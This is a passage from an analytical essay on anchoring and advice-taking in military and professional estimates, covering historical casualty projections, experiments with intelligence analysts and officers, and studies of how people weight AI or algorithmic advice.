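Unlike an experimenter, a historian usually has only one group that saw one initial estimate, and cannot know what the group would have estimated without it. Suppose a staff sees an estimate of 30,000 casualties and later writes 20,000. If the staff would have written 20,000 anyway, the first number had no effect. If they would have written 10,000, they gave the first number a weight of one half, because 0.5 × 30,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 is 20,000. The archived papers would look the same in both cases. Even in the second case, the staff made an error only if the first estimate deserved a weight of less than one half.

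Agreement between staffs is also hard to interpret. For southern Kyushu, the Joint War Plans Committee's table implied 106,000 casualties and MacArthur's staff projected 105,050. The figures may be close because the two groups worked separately but used similar methods and past battles, or because one group had seen the other's number and anchored on it.

Historians also tend to study estimates that turned out to be badly wrong or were part of a famous decision. An initial estimate that stayed in use and proved accurate attracts little attention, even if the people who repeated it were just as anchored to it. Three well-known wars therefore can't show how often anchoring happens.

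The records have gaps, some of them deliberate. The Joint Planning Staff removed the casualty table in 1945, and secrecy about codebreaking kept intercepted messages out of the minutes of many meetings. Memoirs and later letters are a poor substitute. In 1953, Truman wrote to an Air Force historian that Marshall had predicted at least a quarter of a million casualties from invading Japan, and perhaps a million. The CIA history reports that Truman's draft gave only the lower figure. His staff added the million so that the letter would not contradict a published article by Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War. A historian who had only the final letter might have concluded that Stimson's number had anchored Truman's memory. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited* describes how historians were still arguing fifty years later over whether the million was an after-the-fact justification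 for the atomic bomb.

Drafts and dated cables are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. Truman could not have been anchored at the June meeting by a casualty table that nobody had shown him. MacArthur backed away from his staff's figure after a cable about the President's concerns, which suggests pressure. Documents revealed similar pressure in the 1967 dispute over enemy strength in Vietnam. A strong case for anchoring would require two staffs that had the same intelligence and methods but started from different figures, and whose later estimates stayed apart for no other apparent reason. None of these three wars provides such a comparison.

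## Experiments with analysts and officers given an earlier human estimate

Experimenters can give two groups the same intelligence but different starting figures, a comparison that wartime records lack. Researchers have run such experiments with Swedish officers and Israeli intelligence analysts, and have tested how the order of evidence affects American analysts and air-defence officers. The earlier estimates in these studies all came from people. West Point cadets and national security professionals have taken part in separate experiments with algorithmic advice.

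### Reluctance to lower a threat level

Swedish military intelligence analysts normally start a threat assessment from the previous one and update it with new information. Bang and Liwång (2016), in *Influences on threat assessment in a military context*, link this practice to anchoring and report that officers were reluctant to lower an earlier assessment. In the experiment, three groups assessed the threat to Swedish units in Afghanistan (Swedish Defense University, *The intelligence services' assessments are influenced by the organizational culture*). One group had no earlier assessments, and the other two had different amounts of material from them.

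The group that did not have the earlier assessments departed furthest from them, while the other two groups stayed close. Most people in those two groups recommended raising the threat level. The university's account gives no group sizes or threat levels, so it is evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size. Staying closer to the earlier assessments was not necessarily a mistake, because they contained information the first group lacked.

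Anchoring does not easily explain the preference for raising the level. Suppose the earlier level was 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. If new reports alone would lead officers to choose 2, anchoring might raise their average to 2.5, and if the reports alone would lead them to choose 4, it might lower their average to 3.5. Officers who were merely reluctant to lower a warning would choose 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. Anchoring and caution both keep the level higher when the threat has fallen, so only a case in which the threat has risen can distinguish them.

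Bang explains this as a "better-safe-than-sorry" strategy, according to Swedish Defense University. An officer who lowers the level shortly before an attack will have to justify it, while nobody is likely to question a raised level after a quiet month. In the doctoral thesis *Military intelligence analysis*, Bang (2017) argues that an organisation's rules and shared beliefs shape how analysts perceive a situation, and therefore how they assess it. If so, training individual officers to resist numbers would not remove the incentive to keep a warning in place.

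A student thesis, *Hur Tungt Väger Ankaret?* (Teixeira Weidenholm and Lindquist, 2025), found a similar asymmetry. Its 85 participants rated the severity of fictional threats to Sweden, some of which came with an analyst's rating. Only high ratings from the analyst had a significant effect. This is consistent with participants erring on the side of caution, although the study could have been too small to detect a small effect of the low ratings.

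Caution can also affect a probability estimate when nobody has supplied a figure. In *Hur sannolikt är ”sannolikt”?* (Alak and Svensson, 2021), Swedish intelligence staff and a control group read six fictional reports and estimated how likely the events were. Their estimates changed with the stated seriousness of the consequences, which is a framing effect. Among the individual intelligence departments, the effect was significant in only one. A commander needs separate judgments of likelihood and severity, and a staff that lets severity influence its probabilities combines the two.

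Seeing a number first can lower estimates of danger as well as raise them among people who are not responsible for a missed warning. Between January 1985 and May 1987, the psychologist Scott Plous distributed surveys about nuclear war to more than 2,000 people, and he published the results in 1989. As Plous explains in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, one group first said whether the chance of war between the United States and the Soviet Union was above or below 1 percent. Another group answered the same question about 90 percent, or 99 percent in one version, and a third saw no number. All three groups then gave their own estimates.

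People shown 1 percent gave lower estimates than people who saw no number, and those shown 90 or 99 percent gave higher ones. Asking for the chance that war would not occur, rather than the chance that it would, made no significant difference, and neither did familiarity with nuclear issues or concern about them. The respondents were not commanders, and Plous's chapter does not give the size of the shifts. But the result is easier to interpret than the Swedish one, because caution would not explain why people shown 1 percent gave lower estimates than those who saw no number. Plous warns that estimating the largest arsenal an enemy might have can make an accurate assessment harder afterwards, which is a risk for staffs that begin with the worst case.

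### Israeli analysts given a colleague's figure

The most detailed experiments with military intelligence staff come from Israel. In *Anchoring Effect as a Fundamental Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, Yoffe and Matania (2011) gave students, intelligence cadets and analysts invented scenarios, each with about ten reports from agents, intercepts, photographs and other sources. In each experiment, two groups received materials that differed only in a number or a unit of time.

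| Participants | Quantity | Low and high anchors | Median estimates | Mean estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 students | North Korean soldiers on the border | 20,000; 200,000 | 22,500; 100,000 | 28,000; 196,000 |
| 31 students | Time until a terrorist cell is ready | "Days"; "weeks" | 2 days; 7 days | 3.6 days; 9.3 days |
| 47 cadets | Time until a terrorist cell is ready | "Days"; "weeks" | 2 days; 10.5 days | 4.7 days; 14 days |
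| 37 analysts | Months until missiles are in service | 3; 18 | 3; 15 | 4.9; 14.4 |
| 52 cadets | Months until missiles are in service | 1–6; 12–18 | 3; 12 | 3.2; 13.3 |
| 33 analysts | North Korean soldiers on the border | 20,000; 200,000, from a discredited agent | 15,000; 125,000 | 12,000; 112,000 |

In the missile scenario, the analysts played Russian intelligence officers estimating when Georgia's army would have new anti-tank missiles in service. After the reports, they read that a group of colleagues with the same information had estimated either 3 or 18 months, and that the head of Russian intelligence wanted an outside check. The anchoring index based on the medians was (15 − 3) / (18 − 3), or 0.8.

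That is a large influence, but not necessarily too large. An estimate from one equally skilled colleague with the same reports would deserve a weight of 0.5. The average of four such estimates would deserve 0.8, because the analyst would be one of five equally good judges. The scenario mentioned a group without giving its size, so an analyst could defend a weight of 0.8.

It still made the analysts poor checkers. Reviewers who had seen an estimate of 3 months would have given the chief a median of 3 months, and those who had seen 18 would have given a median of 15, although both groups had read the same reports. Either answer would have seemed to support the original estimate. The questionnaire also made agreement easy, since analysts were asked whether their colleagues' estimate seemed correct and had to give another figure only if they thought it was not.

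The cadets in the same scenario saw a range instead of a single number, and only 11 of the 52 gave an estimate outside it. But Yoffe and Matania had asked for a more precise estimate than the group's range, and some cadets may have taken this as an instruction to choose a number within it.

The analysts' use of information is harder to defend in the experiment with the discredited agent. Analysts estimating the number of North Korean soldiers on the border read the agent's report that the country's leader had ordered an increase to a total of either 20,000 or 200,000. They then learned that a polygraph had shown the agent to be unreliable, that he had lied to his handlers before, and that they should treat all his reports with great caution. The index was still (125,000 − 15,000) / (200,000 − 20,000), or 0.61. The report may have deserved some weight, since an unreliable agent is sometimes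 right, but 0.61 is difficult to justify.

Among the analysts who had read 200,000, a quarter gave estimates at or below 10,000 and a quarter gave estimates at or above 200,000. Some apparently discarded the agent's number and others kept it. If a headquarters withdraws a faulty casualty projection, its officers could likewise end up working from very different figures without anyone knowing it.

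If each experiment's groups were equal in size, the published test statistics correspond to differences of about 1.7 standard deviations for the missile analysts, 1.9 for the cadets who saw a range and 1.6 for the analysts with the discredited agent. These are about twice the average of 0.825 in the meta-analysis of anchoring. The statistics for the first student experiment cannot be used because Yoffe and Matania report the same test result for it as for the second, and that result does not fit a sample of 54.

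In the experiments with time units, participants estimated when a terrorist cell in Sri Lanka could launch a model aircraft carrying explosives. Half were asked "within how many days" and half "within how many weeks". Many of those asked about weeks answered in whole weeks, so someone who thought the cell needed two days may have written one week. Such rounding could account for the students' median of 7 days. It does not fully account for the cadets' median of 10.5 days, although participants could also infer from a question about weeks that the person asking expected an answer in weeks.

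All the scenarios concerned places and forces that the participants did not follow in their work. Yoffe and Matania chose these scenarios so that differences in knowledge would not obscure the effect, but they acknowledge that specialists might respond differently. The participants also worked alone from a short questionnaire, while analysts usually follow a developing situation and can ask for more information.

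### How early evidence affects later evidence

After giving their estimates in the terrorism scenario, participants named the reports that had helped them most. One was an intercepted call about a delivery of model aircraft the next day, which suggested that an attack could come soon. Among the students, 12 of 15 choices in the "days" group named this report, compared with 6 of 16 in the "weeks" group. The difference among the cadets was smaller, 15 of 31 against 9 of 25, and could easily be due to chance. Yoffe and Matania suggest that an anchor may lead people to favour evidence that supports it. But because the students chose the reports after answering, they may have been justifying their estimates.

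People can favour evidence that supports their view without having seen any number. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 experiment in which Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner tested US Army tactical intelligence analysts. Working in pairs, the analysts studied an initial battlefield picture, chose the enemy's most likely route of attack from three, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 reports each. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral.

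The analysts' confidence tended to rise whichever route they had chosen first, although the new evidence was balanced and gave them little reason to become more confident. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but they gave such reports less weight than supporting ones, often rated them as neutral and sometimes took them for enemy deception.

A small difference in how analysts weight reports can have a large effect over several rounds. Suppose a pair of analysts starts out 70 percent confident in the northern route over the southern one, which is odds of 2.33 to 1. Each supporting report should double the odds and each contrary report should halve them, so a round with three of each should leave the odds unchanged. If the analysts divide by only 1.5 for each contrary report, the odds rise to 2.33 × 2³ / 1.5³, or 5.5 to 1, after one round. Their confidence rises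 to 85 percent after that round and 97 percent after three.

Cheikes and colleagues tried to reproduce this result with 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked in intelligence. The participants assessed three possible causes of the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa*: a loading error, static electricity and a deliberate act. They received 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15. The first two rounds favoured the loading error and the deliberate act, but later items counted against both, leaving static electricity as the best-supported cause by the researchers' ratings.

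Participants who worked without a structured method gave the loading error an average of 38.3 points out of 100 after the first round and 42.8 after the last. Their average for static electricity fell from 30.2 to 28.5. Cheikes and colleagues consider this only a weak sign of anchoring on an early theory, because individual answers varied widely and participants disagreed with the researchers about the strength of the evidence.

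The evidence of biased weighting was stronger. Across all participants, confidence in a cause correlated at 0.31 with the ratings they gave the next round's evidence about it. The correlation was 0.23 among people with intelligence experience and 0.47 among the others. Participants almost never mistook contrary evidence for support, reversing the researchers' rating in 14 of 984 cases. But their early beliefs were not randomly assigned, so part of the correlation could reflect lasting differences in what they knew. Someone who understood gun machinery, for example, might reasonably have found all the mechanical evidence more convincing.

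Whitesmith, an intelligence researcher, lists both studies among several influential experiments with fewer than 50 participants, but adds that a sample of that size may still be large enough to detect an effect.

Overweighting early reports is especially harmful when the enemy is moving, because older information is more likely to be out of date. Wickens, Ketels and colleagues (2010), in *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration*, simulated intelligence gathering with seven successive cues about an enemy threat. Participants gave the first few cues too much weight. In a second experiment, a short addition to the instructions emphasised the age of the information. Participants then weighted the most recent cues more appropriately, but some anchoring remained.

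Suppose the first three cues indicate a threat of 80 out of 100 and the last four, after an enemy withdrawal, indicate 20. Weighted equally, the seven cues average 46. Counting each of the first three twice raises the average to 56, while counting each of the last four twice lowers it to 36. An officer who overweights the early cues could therefore report a threat above 50 when the latest cues indicate 20.

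### The belief-adjustment model

Other experiments have found the opposite pattern, in which the latest evidence has the most influence. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model in 1992 to explain when each pattern occurs. In this model, people hold a current belief between 0 and 1 and adjust it after each new item. When they judge whether each item supports or contradicts a claim, the rules are:

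new belief = old belief + b × (1 − old belief) × strength, for supporting evidence

new belief = old belief − a × old belief × strength, for contrary evidence

The strength of an item runs from 0 to 1. The person's sensitivity to contrary evidence is a, and their sensitivity to supporting evidence is b. Contrary evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one because there is more belief to lose. Supporting evidence raises a weak belief the most.

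Suppose an air-defence officer is 0.6 confident that an approaching aircraft is hostile and is fully sensitive to both kinds of evidence, so a and b are 1. Supporting evidence of strength 0.5, such as a missing identification signal, raises the officer's confidence to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. Contrary evidence of the same strength, such as a turn into a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft, then lowers it to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. In the reverse order, confidence falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.65. The officer has the same two facts in both cases but considers the aircraft probably hostile only if the missing signal comes last.

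Early evidence has more influence if people become less sensitive to new evidence as information accumulates. If the officer's sensitivity drops to 0.5 for the second item, the first order ends at 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, and the reverse order ends at 0.475. Tiredness or growing certainty could cause such a drop during a long series of reports.

The amount of evidence could help explain why the results differ. Hogarth and Einhorn's experiments varied two critical items, while the Army analysts read 45 reports and the *Iowa* participants read 60. Cheikes and colleagues also suggest this explanation, but no experiment they cite gave the same people both a short and a long series on the same task.

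Leonard Adelman, a co-author of the *Iowa* study, had earlier studied the order of evidence in air defence. Cheikes and colleagues report that in his 1997 experiment, which used five critical items, early information had more influence when the situation let people explain away later evidence that contradicted their belief. Otherwise, later information had more influence. For example, an officer who already believes an aircraft is friendly might attribute its departure from the safe corridor to a storm. In clear weather, the officer could not explain it that way, so the departure should count for more.

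The belief-adjustment model also suggests that the influence of a first estimate should fade quickly when strong evidence follows and persist when later reports are weak. Suppose one officer starts at a probability of 0.9 because a colleague gave that estimate, and another starts at 0.6. With full sensitivity, the missing signal and the turn into the corridor each halve the gap between them, from 0.3 to 0.15 and then to 0.075. Seven weak items of strength 0.1 would leave 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, of the original gap. The Israeli analysts in the missile scenario saw their colleagues' estimate after all ten reports, so no later evidence could reduce its influence.

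## Experiments with people given a machine's estimate

The Israeli analysts stayed close to figures they thought came from colleagues. People given a machine's figure have responded less consistently. The average weight they gave it ranged from about 0.14 among volunteer forecasters to nearly 0.5 among pathologists. Soldiers and cadets in experiments with AI advice chose between fixed options instead of estimating a quantity.

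### Forecasters and national security professionals before modern AI

Two older studies come closest to the forecasts that commanders need, although their machines were much weaker than today's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, recruited 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly government employees and contractors, and 301 members of the public who took part online. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events:

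- Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016.
- A North American or EU government, or the EU itself, would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016.
- Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017.

Participants then saw advice and could revise their answers. Everyone saw the same numbers, but some participants read that the numbers came from an algorithm and others that they came from people. For the three events, the advice was actually the average forecast from a public forecasting tournament.

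The online participants gave the advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. This matched an earlier experiment by Logg and colleagues, in which 202 people guessing a weight from a photograph gave advice a weight of 0.45 if it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if it came from people. The professionals gave the advice little weight under either label, less than the 0.3 typical for human advice. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and about equally accurate when it was labeled as coming from people.

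Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate. That is plausible, but it rests on only three forecasts, and the advice was not especially good. It gave Tesla a 20 percent chance of reaching its target, and Tesla narrowly missed. It gave sanctions a 12 percent chance and Britain's formal exit notice a 54 percent chance, and both happened. Copying all three forecasts would have produced an average Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. The sanctions came on 29 December 2016, and if they had come three days later, the same advice would have scored 0.09.

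The professionals may have been overconfident in their own judgment rather than suspicious of machines, since they also discounted advice from people. In another of the experiments, 403 online participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. An algorithm's estimate was chosen by 88 percent when the alternative was another participant's, but by only 66 percent when the alternative was their own.

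*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) examines a geopolitical forecasting tournament run for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Unpaid volunteers assigned probabilities to ranges of values, such as possible exchange rates for the South Korean won on a given day. All saw a chart of past values, and a randomly chosen group also saw a forecast from a statistical model that extended the trends in the chart. The platform's designers hoped people would anchor on this forecast and so start from a sensible baseline.

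Nobody recorded an estimate before seeing the model's forecast, so Abeliuk and colleagues could not calculate each person's weight of advice. They used the group without the model as a control. Because chance determined who was in which group, the control group's forecasts show roughly what the other group would have thought without the model. If w is the weight on the model, then

average with the model = (1 − w) × average without the model + w × model's forecast

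Suppose the control group gives an outcome a 40 percent chance on average and the model's estimate is 80 percent. If the group that saw this estimate averages 45.6 percent, it has moved 5.6 of the 40 points toward the model. The weight w is then 0.14, which was the average across the tournament.

The spread of the forecasts also narrowed, as it does when people blend their views with the same number. A weight of 0.14 on that number should reduce the variance to 0.86², or 74 percent, of its original value. The reported variance fell from 0.073 to 0.052, or to 71 percent of its original value. The simple formula therefore describes the data fairly well, although this is not an independent check because the calculation of w already used the spread.

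The 0.14 is an average weight, so it does not show how individuals behaved. It also does not distinguish confidence in one's own view from distrust of the machine.

A low weight may have been reasonable, because the model sometimes forecast worse than the volunteers. If the errors were independent, 0.14 would be the best weight for a model whose errors had a standard deviation about 2.5 times the volunteers'. After adjustment for other factors, the better forecasters gave the model a weight of about 0.15, compared with 0.07 for the less skilled, and they were better at recognising when it would help. Both groups gave it more weight when it supported the view they already favoured.

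Some forecasters still anchored on the model's forecast. On one question about the Korean won, the control group moved toward the correct answer as the date approached, while the forecasters who could see the model's forecast stayed closer to it. A commander who usually ignores a planning tool could likewise stay too close to its estimate when that estimate is badly out of date.

### Cadets and soldiers advised by AI

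The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets, tested in May 2025, with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants first had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. Any recommendation, from either an AI or a human analyst, came afterward.

The main comparison covers AI advice in the easier trials, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). The trial totals include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

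Military training is one possible reason for the difference. But the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of their practice answers right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. In a choice between two answers, 52 percent is barely better than guessing, so the civilians had more reason to accept help. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. They could not adjust for the three years between the tests, during which AI chatbots became widely used.

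Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues infer that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. Judging by the published numbers, these rates appear to overstate aversion. Each cadet had five easier trials, and 44 percent of all trials included AI advice, so about 519 easier trials should have included it, close to the 516 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to cover every easier trial with AI advice, not just those in which the AI disagreed with the participant. If so, it counts cadets as rejecting correct advice when they identified an aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept their answer.

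Cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6 percent of the time when they read that testing was still under way. They responded about equally to the AI and the human analyst. Among the civilians, neither the description of testing nor the type of adviser made a reliable difference.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest military study. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI.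 The gap was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky says the study found no evidence of automation bias and challenges the common assumption that soldiers simply approve what a machine recommends. The result counts against the idea that they defer to a machine more than to a person, but it cannot show that they deferred to either by the right amount. Suppose participants should approve 40 percent of the strikes in a set of scenarios. If they approve 70 percent when an officer recommends them and 60 percent when a machine does, they defer less to the machine but still approve too many of the strikes it recommends.

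More detail can also make people trust a poor recommendation. A list of intercepted calls and sightings helps an officer judge a target only if the officer can tell whether the reports are reliable and whether important ones are missing. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

Neither military experiment measured anchoring, because participants could only accept or reject a recommendation. The results therefore provide little evidence of how far the same people would depart from a projection of 120 casualties.

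### Pathologists estimating percentages

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues provides the clearest evidence on how professionals estimate a number with a machine's help. Pathologists usually judge the percentage of tumour cells by eye because counting takes too long, and their estimates often differ widely. The AI in the experiment detected and classified the cells, then calculated the percentage. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

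In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's earlier estimate 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues cite a similar result for general practitioners assessing cancer risk, who gave an AI's advice a mean weight of about 0.54.

The 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. The experts had made their first estimates two weeks earlier, and nobody repeated the task without the AI. Suppose an image contains 40 percent tumour cells and the AI estimates 42. An expert who answered 30 the first time might answer 36 on another day without any help. This change would count as movement toward the AI. But chance variation is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because experts also moved toward the AI when its estimate was less accurate than their own, though not as far.

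Half the images came with a ten-second countdown, which raised the weight experts gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. This was reasonable, because the countdown also made their unaided estimates worse. Their average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. The AI reduced the average error by 1.8 points without the countdown and 3.1 points with it, although the difference between these gains could be due to chance.

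Experts abandoned a correct assessment for wrong advice 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, so hurrying did not make this more common. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it), but with so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

The AI made estimates more accurate on average but did not improve every decision based on them. Rosbach and colleagues counted an assessment as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum needed for one type of DNA test. By this standard, the AI led experts to correct 29 wrong assessments and abandon 38 correct ones. A commander could face the same problem when deciding whether to cancel a crossing if it is expected to cause more than 200 casualties. If the true figure is 220, an estimate that moves from 260 to 190 becomes more accurate but now supports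 the wrong decision.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI. On the alternative measure of reliance, which runs from 0 to 1, the score fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. The predicted score is therefore 0.18 lower for someone with more than 15 years of experience than for someone with less than five. Only two participants had less than five years, so the estimate for beginners is weak. Lower reliance was not always better, since an experienced pathologist can dismiss a correct figure.

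Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were more confident in their final, aided answers relied on it more. Agreeing with the AI may have raised their confidence, or they may have agreed with it because they already trusted it. A commander's certainty after reading a machine's projection would therefore be poor evidence of independent judgment.

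### Two AI recommendations for the same pension

Most of these studies compare a person's answer with a single machine figure. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned people different AI recommendations, as classic anchoring experiments assign high or low numbers. They asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 investments. Each participant made an initial choice, saw one of two AI portfolios and then chose again. A bonus depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation.

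One recommended portfolio was aggressive, with 30 percent in one of the riskiest investments, and the other was cautious, with 5 percent in the same investment. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37 percent of the difference between the recommendations, a share that works like an anchoring index. If that share were the same for every investment, people who saw the aggressive portfolio would put about 9 percentage points more into the risky investment than people who saw the cautious one.

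The average combines different responses. About 19 percent of participants changed nothing. Of those who revised their portfolios, 95 percent moved toward the recommendation, making about half of the suggested change. Many also made changes that the AI had not suggested.

About 27 percent of participants believed that their original portfolio offered a higher return and lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3 percent. People with this belief changed their portfolios as much as others did, but moved less toward the recommendation. Choi and colleagues asked about the belief after the final choice, so participants may have used it to justify what they had already done.

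No portfolio was right for everyone, so 37 percent cannot be called too much or too little. More troubling, the choice of AI model changed how much risk people took. Choi and colleagues had given GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o the same information, but GPT-4 Turbo produced the aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o the cautious one. Each model was also inconsistent with itself. In 100 attempts with the same request, GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio 32 times, and GPT-4o gave its most common one 16 times. The experiment took place in spring 2024, and newer models may be more consistent.

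A staff that asks a language model for a casualty estimate could have the same problem. Suppose one run gives 120 casualties and another would give 220. If the officer stops after the first run and the commander responds as the pension savers did, the commander's estimate will be about 37 casualties lower than if the first run had given 220.

### Why the weights differ

The table compares the studies that measured how far people moved toward a machine's figure. Their methods differ, so small differences between the weights mean little.

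| Study | Participants | Machine's figure | When participants gave their own estimate | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | 202 online participants | Body weight from a photograph | Just before the advice | 0.45 |
| Logg and colleagues | 70 national security professionals | Body weight and three probabilities | Just before the advice | Below 0.3 |
| Abeliuk and colleagues | Volunteer forecasters | Probabilities based on past data | No separate estimate | 0.14 |
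| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Percentage of tumour cells | Two weeks earlier | 0.44 |
| Choi and colleagues | 400 employees | Pension portfolio | Just before the advice | 0.37 |

The order of the estimates alone does not explain the pattern. The volunteer forecasters gave the model's estimate the least weight, even though they had not committed to a number before seeing it and so had no earlier answer to defend. Order may still have mattered for the pathologists. After two weeks, few would have remembered their first estimate for a particular image, so it was less likely to keep them from adopting the AI's figure than an estimate they had just written down.

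A better explanation for the low weight the forecasters gave the machine's estimates is that the estimates added little new information. Their model extended a chart they could already see, while the pathologists' AI examined individual cells, which the experts could not do in a few seconds. But the pension savers moved more than a third of the way toward the AI's portfolios, which were based on the same table they had studied. They may have trusted the AI to use the table better than they could.

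Professional status does not predict how people respond to advice either. The national security professionals mostly ignored it, while the pathologists gave it almost as much weight as their own earlier estimates. One possible reason is that pathologists know how often they disagree about these percentages. Political forecasters may go months without learning that a forecast was wrong, and can then blame bad luck.

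Users also respond to information about the machine, though not always enough. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 671 people made a visual estimate and then received advice. One group learned that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the other learned that it came from an algorithm that used estimates from 314 people. The first group gave the advice a weight of 0.24, and the second gave it a weight of 0.34. The best weight for the algorithm's advice was close to 1, because an average of 314 estimates is much more reliable than a single guess.

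Verbal explanations have had less consistent effects. More detail removed the Israeli participants' preference for human sources, but a short rationale made no reliable difference to the pension savers. People who saw the rationale followed 41 percent of the difference between the portfolios, compared with 32 percent for those who did not. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

These results do not predict whether a commander would rely on a projection too much or too little. In the river-crossing example from the first section, the commander's unaided estimate is 300 casualties, the simulation's is 120 and the best combination is 240. A commander who gave the simulation the forecasters' weight of 0.14 would settle on about 275, relying on it too little. Using the pathologists' weight of 0.44, the commander would settle on about 221, relying on it too much.

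A casualty projection is like the pathologists' task because a program can process details that a person cannot work through quickly. It is also like the national security forecasts, because the outcome depends on an enemy's choices and an officer may trust professional judgment more than a calculation. The older studies measured reactions to simple statistics and to the word "algorithm", so an officer who has used a capable AI system every day for a year may react differently.

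### What nobody has tested on commanders

No published experiment appears to have given serving commanders different AI estimates of casualties, force requirements, chance of success or days to an objective and measured how much their own estimates changed. The military studies tested choices rather than numerical estimates, which were studied in other professions. Kahn and colleagues call for further experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid- and late-career officers, who may respond differently from cadets in their early twenties.

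In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), 32 intelligence analysts judged whether images were real or AI-generated. That skill matters when an enemy spreads fake photographs, but it does not show how the analysts would use an AI's estimate of enemy strength.

Researchers also have not tested what happens when the estimate concerns a commander's own troops and plan. A commander who has spent a week preparing a crossing may welcome a projection of 120 casualties and look for faults in a projection of 500. If so, the low figure would have more influence than the high one, even if both came from the same program. The Swedish officers, who were reluctant to lower a threat level, might show the opposite pattern. An experiment would need to vary both the projection and whether the commander had designed the plan, because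 researchers who tested only a single high or low figure could not tell anchoring from attachment to the plan or from caution.

No one has followed commanders as they used the same estimating program through a series of exercises. They might learn to ignore a program that had been badly wrong, or stop checking one that had been right ten times. Exercises could provide some of the feedback that war does not, although the program's accuracy in a simulated battle would partly depend on whether it shared the exercise software's assumptions.

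A first experiment would not require classified software or a real operation. Yoffe and Matania used a short questionnaire with only 37 analysts to compare the effects of colleagues' estimates of 3 and 18 months. Researchers could give officers the same reports, attributing the figures to an AI in some questionnaires and to colleagues in others. By adding a group that saw no figure, they could measure how far each number shifted officers' estimates and whether attributing it to an AI changed the effect.

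## Whether expertise, time and high stakes weaken the pull

Unlike most participants in anchoring experiments, commanders have long training, sometimes have hours to study a projection, and make decisions on which lives depend. Researchers have tested whether experience, time and high stakes reduce anchoring, mostly in studies of estate agents, lawyers and students.

### Professionals judging familiar quantities

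In Northcraft and Neale's 1987 experiment, dozens of estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, spent 20 minutes touring one of two houses and then valued it. According to *Anchoring and Adjustment*, every agent received a ten-page packet with details of the house and comparable properties nearby. The packets differed only in the listing price, which was about 4 or 12 percent above or below the official appraisal. The table gives the results for a house appraised at $135,000.

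| Listing price | Agents' average estimate of the appraised value |
|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 |

Between the lowest and highest listing prices, the estimates rose by $14,550, or 49 percent of the difference in price. Nearly all of this rise came between the two lowest prices, and from $129,900 to $149,900 the estimates rose by only about $2,000, or 10 percent of the difference. The agents may have known the market well enough to discount an inflated price but taken a low one as a sign of a hidden fault. The groups were also small enough that the pattern could be partly due to chance. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their three main considerations, though some may have been reluctant to admit using it. A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring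 index of 67 percent among agents.

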